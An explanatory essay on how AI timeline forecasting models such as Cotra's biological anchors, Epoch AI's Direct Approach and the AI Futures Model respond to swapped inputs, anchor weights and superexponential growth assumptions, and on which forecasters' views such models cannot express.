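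Forecasters can build such links into a simulation, but they may disagree about them. In the December version of the AI Futures Model, the parameters for progress in coding and in research taste tend to be high or low together, which makes early dates more likely to come with fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if advanced AI arrived late, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. Two people could enter the same median and range for every parameter and still disagree about whether early dates make a fast takeoff more likely.

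Each simulation has a complete set of inputs, so filtering whole simulations keeps linked inputs together, and forecasters don't have to decide which parameters to hold fixed. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast. The chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's August simulations. They kept only the simulations that matched the estimate, which put the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth. Two forecasters could filter their own simulations with the same observation and see how much of the gap between their dates remained.

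## What happened when superforecasters' inputs went into other people's models

Kokotajlo and Lifland built their model together and accept most of its structure. Swapping inputs is a harder test when the inputs come from people who didn't help build the model and might not accept it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tried this twice in 2023 with answers from a tournament it had run in 2022.

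The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war, and answered many smaller questions about technology. They discussed their answers in teams and could win prizes for good explanations.

### From tournament questions to Cotra's inputs

Three of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. They concerned the price of computing power on a widely used processor, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how much less computation it would take to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Between 31 and 32 superforecasters answered each one. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, used their median answers for 2024 as starting values and calculated the trends from pairs of dates:

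doubling time = years between the two forecasts ÷ log₂(later forecast ÷ earlier forecast)

For spending and prices the dates were 2024 and 2050, and for algorithms they were 2024 and 2030. These are the values that Hadshar compared:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
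| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the training requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

Some of these differences come from the questions. The superforecasters forecast a chip's retail price, while Cotra's figure allows for large companies paying a half or a third as much. On a log scale, that accounts for roughly half of the fivefold difference in the first row. Cotra also counted improvements specific to machine learning, such as less precise arithmetic, which the price question left out.

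The difference over spending looks more like a real disagreement. Many forecasters multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest amount, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative AI. Some teams argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small.

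Hadshar entered the superforecasters' values into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet and left the training requirement unchanged. She also ran the most aggressive and most conservative values, taken from the ends of their 90% ranges.

| Chance that enough computation is affordable | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' medians | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
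| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

Exchanging the inputs therefore moved the median by about 40 years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 2080 instead of 2090 for the same calculation. With these inputs, the model gave 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088, so 2090 fits better.

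### Why spending and prices made most of the difference

Hadshar found that most of the gap came from the growth of spending and the fall in the price of computation, with spending the larger of the two. Extending both sides' trends to 2050 shows why:

| In 2050 | Cotra | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | about $550 billion | about $300 million | 1,800 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 70 |
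| Affordable FLOP | 2 × 10³³ | 2 × 10²⁸ | about 125,000 |

By then, Cotra's spending has reached the spreadsheet's limit, while the superforecasters' spending is still far below it. Spending accounts for a little over three of the five orders of magnitude between the two sides, and prices account for a little under two.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, but this did little to narrow the gap. Hadshar tested a slower rate to allow, as Cotra had, for image classification being an easy case. Lengthening the halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7 barely changed the output, probably because faster progress only reaches the spreadsheet's limit on algorithmic improvement sooner.

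### The second swap: Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in May 2023, is also compute-anchored, but it takes the training requirement from a *scaling law* instead of from biology. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a language model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more text. This one is

error = E + 306 × N^(−0.34) + 411 × D^(−0.28)

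N is the number of internal values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are avoidable error, and as they shrink, the model's writing becomes harder to tell from a person's.

Epoch AI's researchers then assumed that AI would be transformative if a human judge had to read roughly a scientific paper's worth of its work to reliably tell it from an expert's. Their 80% range for that length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a midpoint of about 21,000. They also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal one, so an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens.

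The less avoidable error a model makes, the more text an ideal judge needs. Doubling the required length means halving the avoidable error, which takes about 90 times as much computation with the exponents above. The computation required therefore varies by some 13 orders of magnitude across Epoch AI's range of lengths. Epoch AI narrowed the distribution and shifted it towards lower values because it considers the method an upper bound. The requirement still depends on a judgement about what counts as good enough, much as Cotra's depends on a judgement about horizon length.

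The rest of the calculation resembles Cotra's, except that the simulation draws growth rates from distributions instead of using a single value for each.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, replaced three of the defaults with tournament forecasts:

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
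| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| **Output:** median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' answers about algorithms were the same ones Hadshar had used in the first swap. They had moved the date earlier in that swap because Cotra expected slower progress than the superforecasters did, but they moved it later in this one because Epoch AI expected faster progress.

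Hadshar gives a second range for Epoch AI's default rate of algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75. Epoch AI's record of changes shows that this was the default until 31 July 2023, when 0.21 to 0.65 replaced it. She published on 20 August, so the lower range was correct by then. It is less clear which range produced the median of 2036. She writes that neither the superforecasters' range nor the experts' overlaps with Epoch AI's. For the experts, this is true only with the older default, so she may have run the model before the change. The superforecasters' range falls below both defaults, so they expected slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI in either case.

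Epoch AI raised its default growth rates for spending and algorithms that October. After this and other changes, the model's median with default inputs is 2029.

### The disagreement that remained

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that asked directly about transformative AI. Their median probability that it would arrive by 2070 was 3.75%. Cotra's model gave 35% when run with the superforecasters' own inputs, and the Direct Approach model gave 53%.

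The figures for 2100 show how little of the disagreement the exchanged inputs explain:

| Chance by 2100 | Cotra's model | Direct Approach model |
|---|---|---|
| With the original inputs | 78% | 80% |
| With the superforecasters' inputs | 60% | 66% |
| Superforecasters' direct answer | 3% | 3% |
| Share of the gap explained by the swap | 24% | 18% |

Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' in her model accounts for 18 of the 75 percentage points between the result with her own inputs and the superforecasters' answer, leaving 57 points unexplained. Comparing the logarithms of the odds instead, which treats a move from 3% to 6% as larger than one from 60% to 63%, lowers the explained share to 18% and 15%.

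The residual is an imperfect measure, though, because the survey counted AI as transformative only if world GDP in some year exceeded the highest earlier figure by more than 15%. Someone could expect a developer to afford the training run, which is all that Cotra's model estimates, without expecting such growth. When the superforecasters were asked about AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the world comparably, their median for 2070 rose to 13%, which is still far below 35% or 53%.

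The result was very different for a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed by a given year. Hadshar reports superforecaster medians of 21% for 2050 and 75% for 2100. Cotra's model gave 20% and 60% with their inputs, so there was almost no residual in 2050, and the superforecasters' own forecast for 2100 was higher than the model's. The question is vague, and far fewer people answered it than the survey. But the result suggests that much of the 57 points could come from doubts about explosive economic growth, or from inconsistent answers to differently worded questions. The survey answers were not entirely consistent either, since the superforecasters gave 15% growth a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070.

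The other major gap in the exercise is that nobody asked the superforecasters for a training requirement. A high enough requirement could explain the whole residual. On their trends, the largest training run in 2100 would cost about $18 billion and use about 5 × 10³³ FLOP. To get 3% from Cotra's model, they would have to be 97% sure that this run would be too small even after 80 years of better algorithms. Four of Cotra's six anchors have medians below or close to that amount before any improvement in algorithms.

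A few superforecasters may hold such a view, but it seems more likely that most would reject the calculation. Some teams argued that scaling laws might stop holding and that AI would need new breakthroughs. Someone who believes this has no obvious number to enter into a model that derives its requirement from a scaling law. Hadshar thought the forecasters were unlikely to accept either model's assumptions.

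### Kokotajlo's objection

Hadshar also chose her own inputs after weighing both sides' arguments. Those inputs gave a 53% chance of affordable computation by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's. She didn't adopt this as her own timeline, partly because she hadn't formed a view on the training requirement.

Kokotajlo replied that the requirement was by far the most important input and the most subjective. When he kept Cotra's other inputs and entered a distribution for the requirement that he considered reasonable, the median was about 2030. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could make the median as late as anyone liked. He therefore considered the swap good practice for the real task of thinking about the requirement.

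Hadshar agreed that the requirement mattered more, but she pointed out that for anyone who accepted Cotra's distribution, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. The inputs might therefore matter a great deal to other people even if they made no difference to Kokotajlo.

She may have conceded too much. The worked example for Cotra's model can be run with her requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP or with 3 × 10²⁹, the figure Kokotajlo had entered in Davidson's playground. In both cases the requirement halves every three years:

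| Training requirement, 2020 algorithms | Cotra's spending and prices | Superforecasters' spending and prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2045 | 2068 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2029 | 2042 |

With Kokotajlo's requirement, the superforecasters' values add 13 years, a substantial delay for someone who expects advanced AI by 2030. Another participant in the discussion argued that the requirement was the crux between Kokotajlo and Cotra because they roughly agreed on everything else, and that Kokotajlo's date would also move considerably if he believed the superforecasters about spending.

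The same participant added that superforecasters who accepted Kokotajlo's requirement would probably have forecast more spending. Companies have more reason to pay for a large training run if they think it will produce transformative AI. Combining Kokotajlo's requirement with the superforecasters' spending forecasts could therefore describe a future that neither side expects.

Kokotajlo didn't take the superforecasters' spending forecasts seriously. He noted that even the aggressive ones put the cost of the largest training run at about $70 million in 2025 and had that cost taking more than six years to double. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing. Another commenter defended the forecasts as low but not ridiculous, since the superforecasters had made them before ChatGPT came out.

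### How the inputs fared

Hadshar notes that if Epoch AI was right that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, the superforecasters' spending forecast of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed that October. In Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, the most expensive known training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. That is probably more than the $300 million the superforecasters' trend implies for 2050. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but spending has since doubled about once a year, faster than she assumed.

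Forecasts of the price of computation are harder to judge. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best chips was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is above Cotra's figure for 2025 and six times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. But the Direct Approach model used 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2023, to match what developers achieved in large training runs, and the superforecasters were closer to that. Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's trends for spending and prices as fairly accurate. Cotra and the superforecasters both seem to have been too cautious about algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls severalfold or more each year.

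The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines four AI questions with known answers. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, while experts in the field gave them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. This is a reason to distrust their inputs, but it is weaker evidence against their long-range forecasts, because participants' accuracy across all the tournament questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century.

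Superforecasters have since forecast much earlier dates, though for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey on whether and when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters' two answers together imply about a 40% chance by 2047. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters had given a 13% chance that AI could replace all labour, including physical work, by 2070.

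The 2026 survey also asked about time horizons, so its answers could be used as inputs to the AI Futures Model. The superforecasters' median forecasts for the 80% horizon were 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028. These forecasts imply a doubling time of 10 to 20 months, compared with the 4 months Kokotajlo entered in April and Lifland's 4.5 months. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

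## Anchor weights and switches that turn disputes about structure into numbers

Someone who rejects a model's equations can't express that objection by changing a growth rate. Designers partly solve this problem by building several rival assumptions into one model. A user then assigns probabilities to these assumptions, or sets a *structural toggle*, a switch that changes an equation or turns off part of the model. Two people who disagree about structure then enter different numbers, which they can swap like any other inputs.

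### Adding up the anchors

In Cotra's spreadsheet, the rivals are the six anchors for the training requirement. An *anchor weight* is the probability a user gives to one of them, and the spreadsheet combines them by adding:

chance by a given year = sum over all anchors of (weight × chance by that year if the anchor is right)

Statisticians call this a *mixture*. In the worked example for Cotra's model, developers at the start of 2045 can afford the equivalent of 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Suppose each anchor's requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on Cotra's median for that anchor, with about two-thirds of the probability within two orders of magnitude of the median. Cotra's actual curves have other shapes. The table compares her weights with those of a second user, who accepts all her other inputs but thinks AI will have to train on much longer tasks.

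| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Chance by 2045 if right | Cotra's weight | Second user's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | over 99% | 5% | 0% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 97% | 20% | 5% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 83% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 58% | 30% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 0.1% | 10% | 25% |
| None of these | higher than all six | 0% | 10% | 10% |
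| **Combined chance by 2045** | | | **51%** | **23%** |

The weights alone lower the chance by 28 percentage points, and they move the median date from 2044 to 2058.

The weights must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another, and the effect depends on which anchors change. Moving 15 points from the short horizon to the long one lowers the chance by 14 points, which is half the gap between the two users. Moving 15 points from the long horizon to evolution lowers it by less than one point, because an AI is not affordable by 2045 under either anchor. The two users' views on long training tasks versus evolution therefore make almost no difference to what they expect by then.

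### The evolution anchor and the middle of the range

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates what critics found strange about Cotra's method with the evolution anchor, which treats every animal except nematodes (tiny worms) as negligible. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors in general and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that if computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford any requirement, however absurd, so the model mostly repeats the assumption that prices will keep falling. Alexander replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when developers will be able to afford a given requirement.

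The dispute over the evolution anchor affects the forecast date less than its prominence suggests. If the first user in the example deletes the anchor and redistributes its 10% proportionally among the other five, the median moves only two years earlier. For any date before about 2060, weight on evolution has almost the same effect as weight on "none of these". Alexander puts the anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP and Cotra's median was about 10⁴¹, but even that difference wouldn't affect the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2045.

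Alexander also found in 2026 that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. The simplified example gives a similar result for the median, if the medium horizon gets 90% and "none of these" keeps its 10%:

| | All six anchors | Medium horizon only |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2044 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2035 | 21% | 6% |
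| Chance by 2045 | 51% | 52% |
| Chance by 2060 | 75% | 88% |

The low and high anchors cancel out in the middle of the distribution but not at its ends. Someone preparing for the possibility of transformative AI by 2035 would care a lot whether its probability was 21% or 6%.

Kokotajlo's view that the training requirement is by far the most important input is compatible with Alexander's finding, because Alexander removed anchors from both ends of the range and left its centre in place, while Kokotajlo moved the centre. In the example, putting all the weight on the lifetime anchor gives a date of about 2025, and putting it all on the evolution anchor gives about 2070. Changing the weights can therefore move the date by about 45 years if they all shift in the same direction.

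Alexander also argues that the growth rate of effective compute matters more than a modest error in the compute requirement. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Faster growth also makes the anchor weights less important, because the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long horizons take 13 years to cross at the slower rate and only 7 at the faster one.

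### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Users of the time horizon models can choose between exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and superexponential growth, with ever shorter doublings. In the superexponential case of the *AI 2027* supplement, each doubling took 90% as long as the last, so

time for n doublings = T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

where T is the time the first doubling takes. However large n gets, the total never exceeds 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten first-doubling times. With the supplement's median of 4.5 months, starting in March 2025, this happens in December 2028.

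The result depends heavily on the figure of 90%:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First-doubling times until the horizon is infinite | Wait if the first doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3.8 years |
| 92% | 12.5 | 4.7 years |
| 95% | 20 | 7.5 years |
| 98% | 50 | 19 years |
| 100% | never | never |

The choice between exponential and superexponential growth also affects how much other inputs matter. Without any AI speedup of research, an exponential trend takes 73 months to reach the 10-year horizon that Lifland required in the supplement, and 45 months to reach Jurkovic's 1.5-month horizon. A superexponential trend takes 37 and 29 months. The disagreement about the required horizon therefore changes the forecast by 28 months under exponential growth and by less than 8 under superexponential growth.

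### titotal's critique and Lifland's reply

titotal, a computational physicist, attacked the superexponential curve in June 2025. The supplement described it only in words, so titotal worked out the equation and found that the curve reached infinity before 2030. At later dates the equation gives meaningless answers involving the square root of −1. Lifland and Jurkovic had allowed no uncertainty about the 90%, although few inputs affected the result more.

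titotal's most striking complaint was that the starting horizon hardly matters. Since the horizon becomes infinite after 10T wherever it starts, an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

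titotal also showed how little the past data could settle. A superexponential curve and a more gently accelerating one, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's measurements about equally well. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a few months.

Turning the superexponential option off did not remove all acceleration, because the simulation applied AI's speed-up of research to both exponential and superexponential trends. Someone who set the probability of superexponential growth to zero, expecting a straight continuation of METR's trend, still got a curve that bent upwards.

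Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They agreed that many curves fit the data, and that their thinking about this one had been underdeveloped when they published it. But for two reasons that don't depend on METR's data, they concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than their original 45%.

One dispute is about how to define the time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal thought an infinite horizon made no sense, because it would mean doing a task that takes a person forever. Lifland thought some of this disagreement came from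 people treating the horizon as a measure of how hard a task is in itself. On that reading, some tasks would be too hard even for a very capable AI.

His second reason is that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work, and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 might therefore take less effective compute than doubling it from one minute to two.

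If its assumptions hold, the argument from infinite horizons shows that growth must speed up eventually, but not that the speed-up has begun or that 90% is the right figure. Lifland accepted that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though he thought this unlikely. From his own experience of programming, he guessed that acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without checking what his answers implied for the model. They suggested that the curve sped up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so he kept it and changed his median from 90% to 92%.

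Lifland accepted titotal's arithmetic on the starting horizon but thought the test had changed only one of two linked inputs. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, then an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. For example, if the present horizon is 15 minutes and the doubling time is 5 months, a horizon of one millisecond is about 20 doublings lower. Each earlier doubling takes longer by a factor of 1/0.9, so the doubling time at one millisecond is about 40 months. Getting back to 15 minutes then takes 29 years, so the starting horizon matters a great deal when both inputs are changed together.

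This answers the complaint but makes the switch harder to use. Someone who changes only the starting horizon, as anyone might in an input swap, gets a result that the model's builders consider mistaken.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the switch with a number that anyone could adjust. At 1, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of effective compute. Below 1, growth is superexponential, and above 1, each doubling takes more compute than the last. Assuming an exponential trend moved Kokotajlo's date back five years, to 2034. That shift is more than twice the gap between his median and Lifland's in April 2026, so whether the trend is exponential, which the two largely agreed on, affected the date more than the question that divided them.

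### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

In an April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. But in a discussion of the update, it already thought that a solid trend in coding uplift would be considerably better, and that revenue might work too. By August, it was using all three to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs.

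The time horizon method extends METR's trend to the required horizon. The revenue method fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to its AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Each forecaster guesses how much revenue the developer would have when it first built the Automated Coder, and the curve gives the corresponding index score.

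The uplift method uses the full model's existing calculation of how much AI speeds up programmers. The inputs to that calculation are today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of AI at which the last task is automated and people are no longer needed. The other two methods set that level directly. In the uplift method, a forecaster instead enters how quickly uplift is growing today, and the model calculates the level.

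The AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for relying less on time horizons. It was unclear which horizon would be enough for the Automated Coder, and disagreement about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. The uplift that corresponds to the Automated Coder seemed less uncertain, and uplift growth seemed closer to exponential. However, time horizons are easier to measure than uplift.

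The forecasters moved most of their weight to a method that depends less on the outcome of the unresolved argument about superexponential growth. This helps someone who wants a forecast date, but it does little to help two people find out which of them is right about long tasks.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each chose their own weights, and all three gave coding uplift the most. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's weight on it from the model's website as 49.9%, which left about half for time horizons and revenue. Readers were most doubtful about revenue. One pointed out that competition could push prices down however capable AI became. Another thought that trial projects and generous financing could raise revenue without any improvement in AI. The forecasters had allowed for some of this by using a median current growth rate of five to seven times a year, although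 Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

The weights hardly affected Kokotajlo's date because his three methods gave nearly the same answer. The uplift method alone had a median of October 2027, compared with November 2027 for his all-things-considered forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters found this agreement somewhat encouraging. It made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, and he stressed that he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give.

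### Limits of averaging

Averaging the dates from two trends can give a date that believers in either trend would find surprising. With Lifland's median inputs from 2025, and assuming that AI doesn't speed up research, the superexponential trend reaches his required horizon in April 2028 and the exponential trend reaches it in April 2031. Weighting these dates by 45% and 55% gives December 2029. A mixture of the two forecasts keeps both possibilities as separate humps in the distribution, but quoting only its median hides them. A plan for 2029 could then be too late if the superexponential trend holds, or premature if the exponential trend does.

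Agreement among the options is also weaker evidence if they share assumptions. Kokotajlo's three methods used different trends, but the same person guessed the inputs, and the same simulation projected effective compute and AI's effect on research. Combining the methods did not prepare the forecasters for the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November from METR's report on Anthropic. They considered changes to the parameters and the structure, but could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong.

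They then added several simpler models. One extended the recent trend in research taste and gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Another extended the speed-up that AI company staff reported in their own work and gave mid-2028. A third used Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated and gave late 2027. These dates also agree fairly well, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company.

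Evidence rarely tests the weights directly. An anchor looks worse if developers pass its training requirement without producing transformative AI. Multiplying GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP by Alexander's factor of 10.7 for each of six years gives about 10²⁹, which is already above the lifetime anchor's median. With the bell curves from the example, six years of this very fast growth without transformative AI barely change the mixture, cutting the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to about 1.5% and the short horizon's from 20% to 18%.

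Alexander goes further and rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how an AI learns, not what it can do once trained, so METR's measurements don't refute that anchor.

Even frequent evidence can mislead if none of the options is true. The usual way to update weights, *Bayesian model averaging*, is

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the option gave to what happened

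If one option is true, its weight tends towards 100% as evidence accumulates. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith used the term *M-open* for problems in which the true model isn't on the list. In such problems, the weight usually goes to the least wrong option, even when a mixture of options would predict better.

Suppose an AI passes half of the tests it takes. One model gives it a 20% chance of passing each test, another gives it 70%, and the two models start with equal weights. After 25 passes in 50 tests, the second model has 99.9% of the weight even though both models are wrong, so the combined forecast is 70%. A fixed mixture with 40% of the weight on the first model and 60% on the second would have given exactly 50%.

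*Stacking* avoids this by choosing the weights whose combined forecasts do best on data the models haven't seen. It needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Monthly revenue or time horizons could supply some, but good forecasts of next month's revenue don't show what level of revenue corresponds to the Automated Coder. The Automated Coder will arrive at most once, and by then the weights will no longer be useful.

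Forecasters can leave some weight for possibilities outside the list, as Cotra did with her 10%. In August, Halstead lowered his model's probabilities by hand because they felt too confident to him. He cut the chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This has about the same effect as putting 11% to 14% on an unnamed option in which the Automated Coder doesn't arrive before 2035. Two people could each reserve 12% this way, one in case data runs short and the other in case AI needs a scientific breakthrough, and swapping their weights would show no disagreement.

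## Views on AI timelines that no setting of these models can express

These models can give almost any date with the right inputs, so a match with someone's forecast is weak evidence that a model represents what they think. A better test also checks whether the model reaches that date for the same reason the person does, and whether new evidence would move the model's date about as far as it would move the person's.

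Suppose a neuroscientist expects advanced AI in 2035 because she thinks somebody will by then have discovered a method that needs very little computation. In the worked example for Cotra's model, a training requirement of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms gives 2035. She doesn't believe the requirement is anywhere near that high, and enters it only to get her date. Here is how the model's date and her own respond to news:

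| News | Model's date | Her date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 2035 |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every year from 2025, instead of every 2.5 years | mid-2031 | 2035 |
| Spending stays at $1 billion | mid-2040 | 2035 |
| A small laboratory gets a promising result with a new method | 2035 | earlier |

The model passes the test on dates and fails the other two. Its forecast changes with data-centre spending, which she considers irrelevant, and it has no input for the laboratory result, which she would care about most. She could adjust the requirement by hand after each piece of news, but then she would be making the forecast herself and using the model only to record it.

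### A training requirement for every date

The same trick works for a whole forecast distribution. In Cotra's model, each year corresponds to the highest requirement that developers can afford by then:

| Year | Requirement that becomes affordable, with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2035 | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 2040 | 1.6 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 2045 | 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP |

Someone who gives advanced AI a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2045 can make the model return exactly that forecast, whatever their reasons for it. They assign a 20% probability that the computation required is below the amount affordable in 2030, 50% that it is below the amount affordable in 2035, and 80% that it is below the amount affordable in 2045. This works for any forecast until affordable computation stops growing.

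Because the compute requirement can be set to produce any date, two people can enter the same requirement and still disagree. Suppose an engineer enters 3 × 10³¹ FLOP because he thinks training advanced AI with methods like today's would take that much. His inputs are then identical to the neuroscientist's, so swapping them reveals no disagreement. But if spending then doubles every year, he moves his forecast to 2031, while she leaves hers at 2035.

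Kokotajlo advised people who worry about a shortage of data to enter a very large requirement, and this has the same weakness. It gives them a late date, but a breakthrough in producing artificial training data would not move that date unless they also changed the requirement. A high enough requirement would also reproduce the superforecasters' 3%, but that would not show that their doubts were about computation.

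Before two people exchange inputs, they can check whether the model can express their views. Each writes down how much a few possible pieces of news would change their forecast date, and then they see whether the same news changes the model's date by a similar amount.

### What the model would need

Views that fail the tests differ in how much of the model would have to change:

| What the view needs | Example |
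|---|---|
| A new value | Data-centre spending will slow down after 2028 |
| A new variable | Somebody has to discover a new method first |
| A different milestone | AI will be able to do most work long before organisations use it |
| No model of this kind | Nobody can date advanced AI more than a couple of years ahead |

Some objections that seem to be about a model's structure can be expressed by changing a parameter's value. A reader of the *AI 2027* forecasts suggested that their assumptions, such as a runaway improvement in software, mattered more than the ranges for the parameters. Lifland replied that the model didn't assume runaway improvement. A substantial share of the simulations had none, the slowest tenth didn't reach superintelligence until after 2100, and a sceptic could enter values that made runaway improvement in software less likely than not.

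### Waiting for a discovery

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, holds a view much like the neuroscientist's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicted that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, eventually will. His main evidence is the human brain, which has to have a design simple enough to fit in a small genome, yet invented farming, science and computers without any redesign. Nobody knows how the brain works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

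Byrnes guessed that developers could train such an AI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics chip, with a thousand times less computation than language models were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost around $5,000 at the 2025 price in the worked example. With that requirement, Cotra's model would imply that advanced AI had been affordable for years. But Byrnes expected the new method in "probably 5 to 25 years". To get 2040, the middle of that range, he would have to enter a requirement about 80 billion times higher than his own estimate.

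The missing variable is the date of the discovery. A model that included it could be very simple:

date of advanced AI = the later of (date someone discovers a sufficient method, date a developer can afford to use it)

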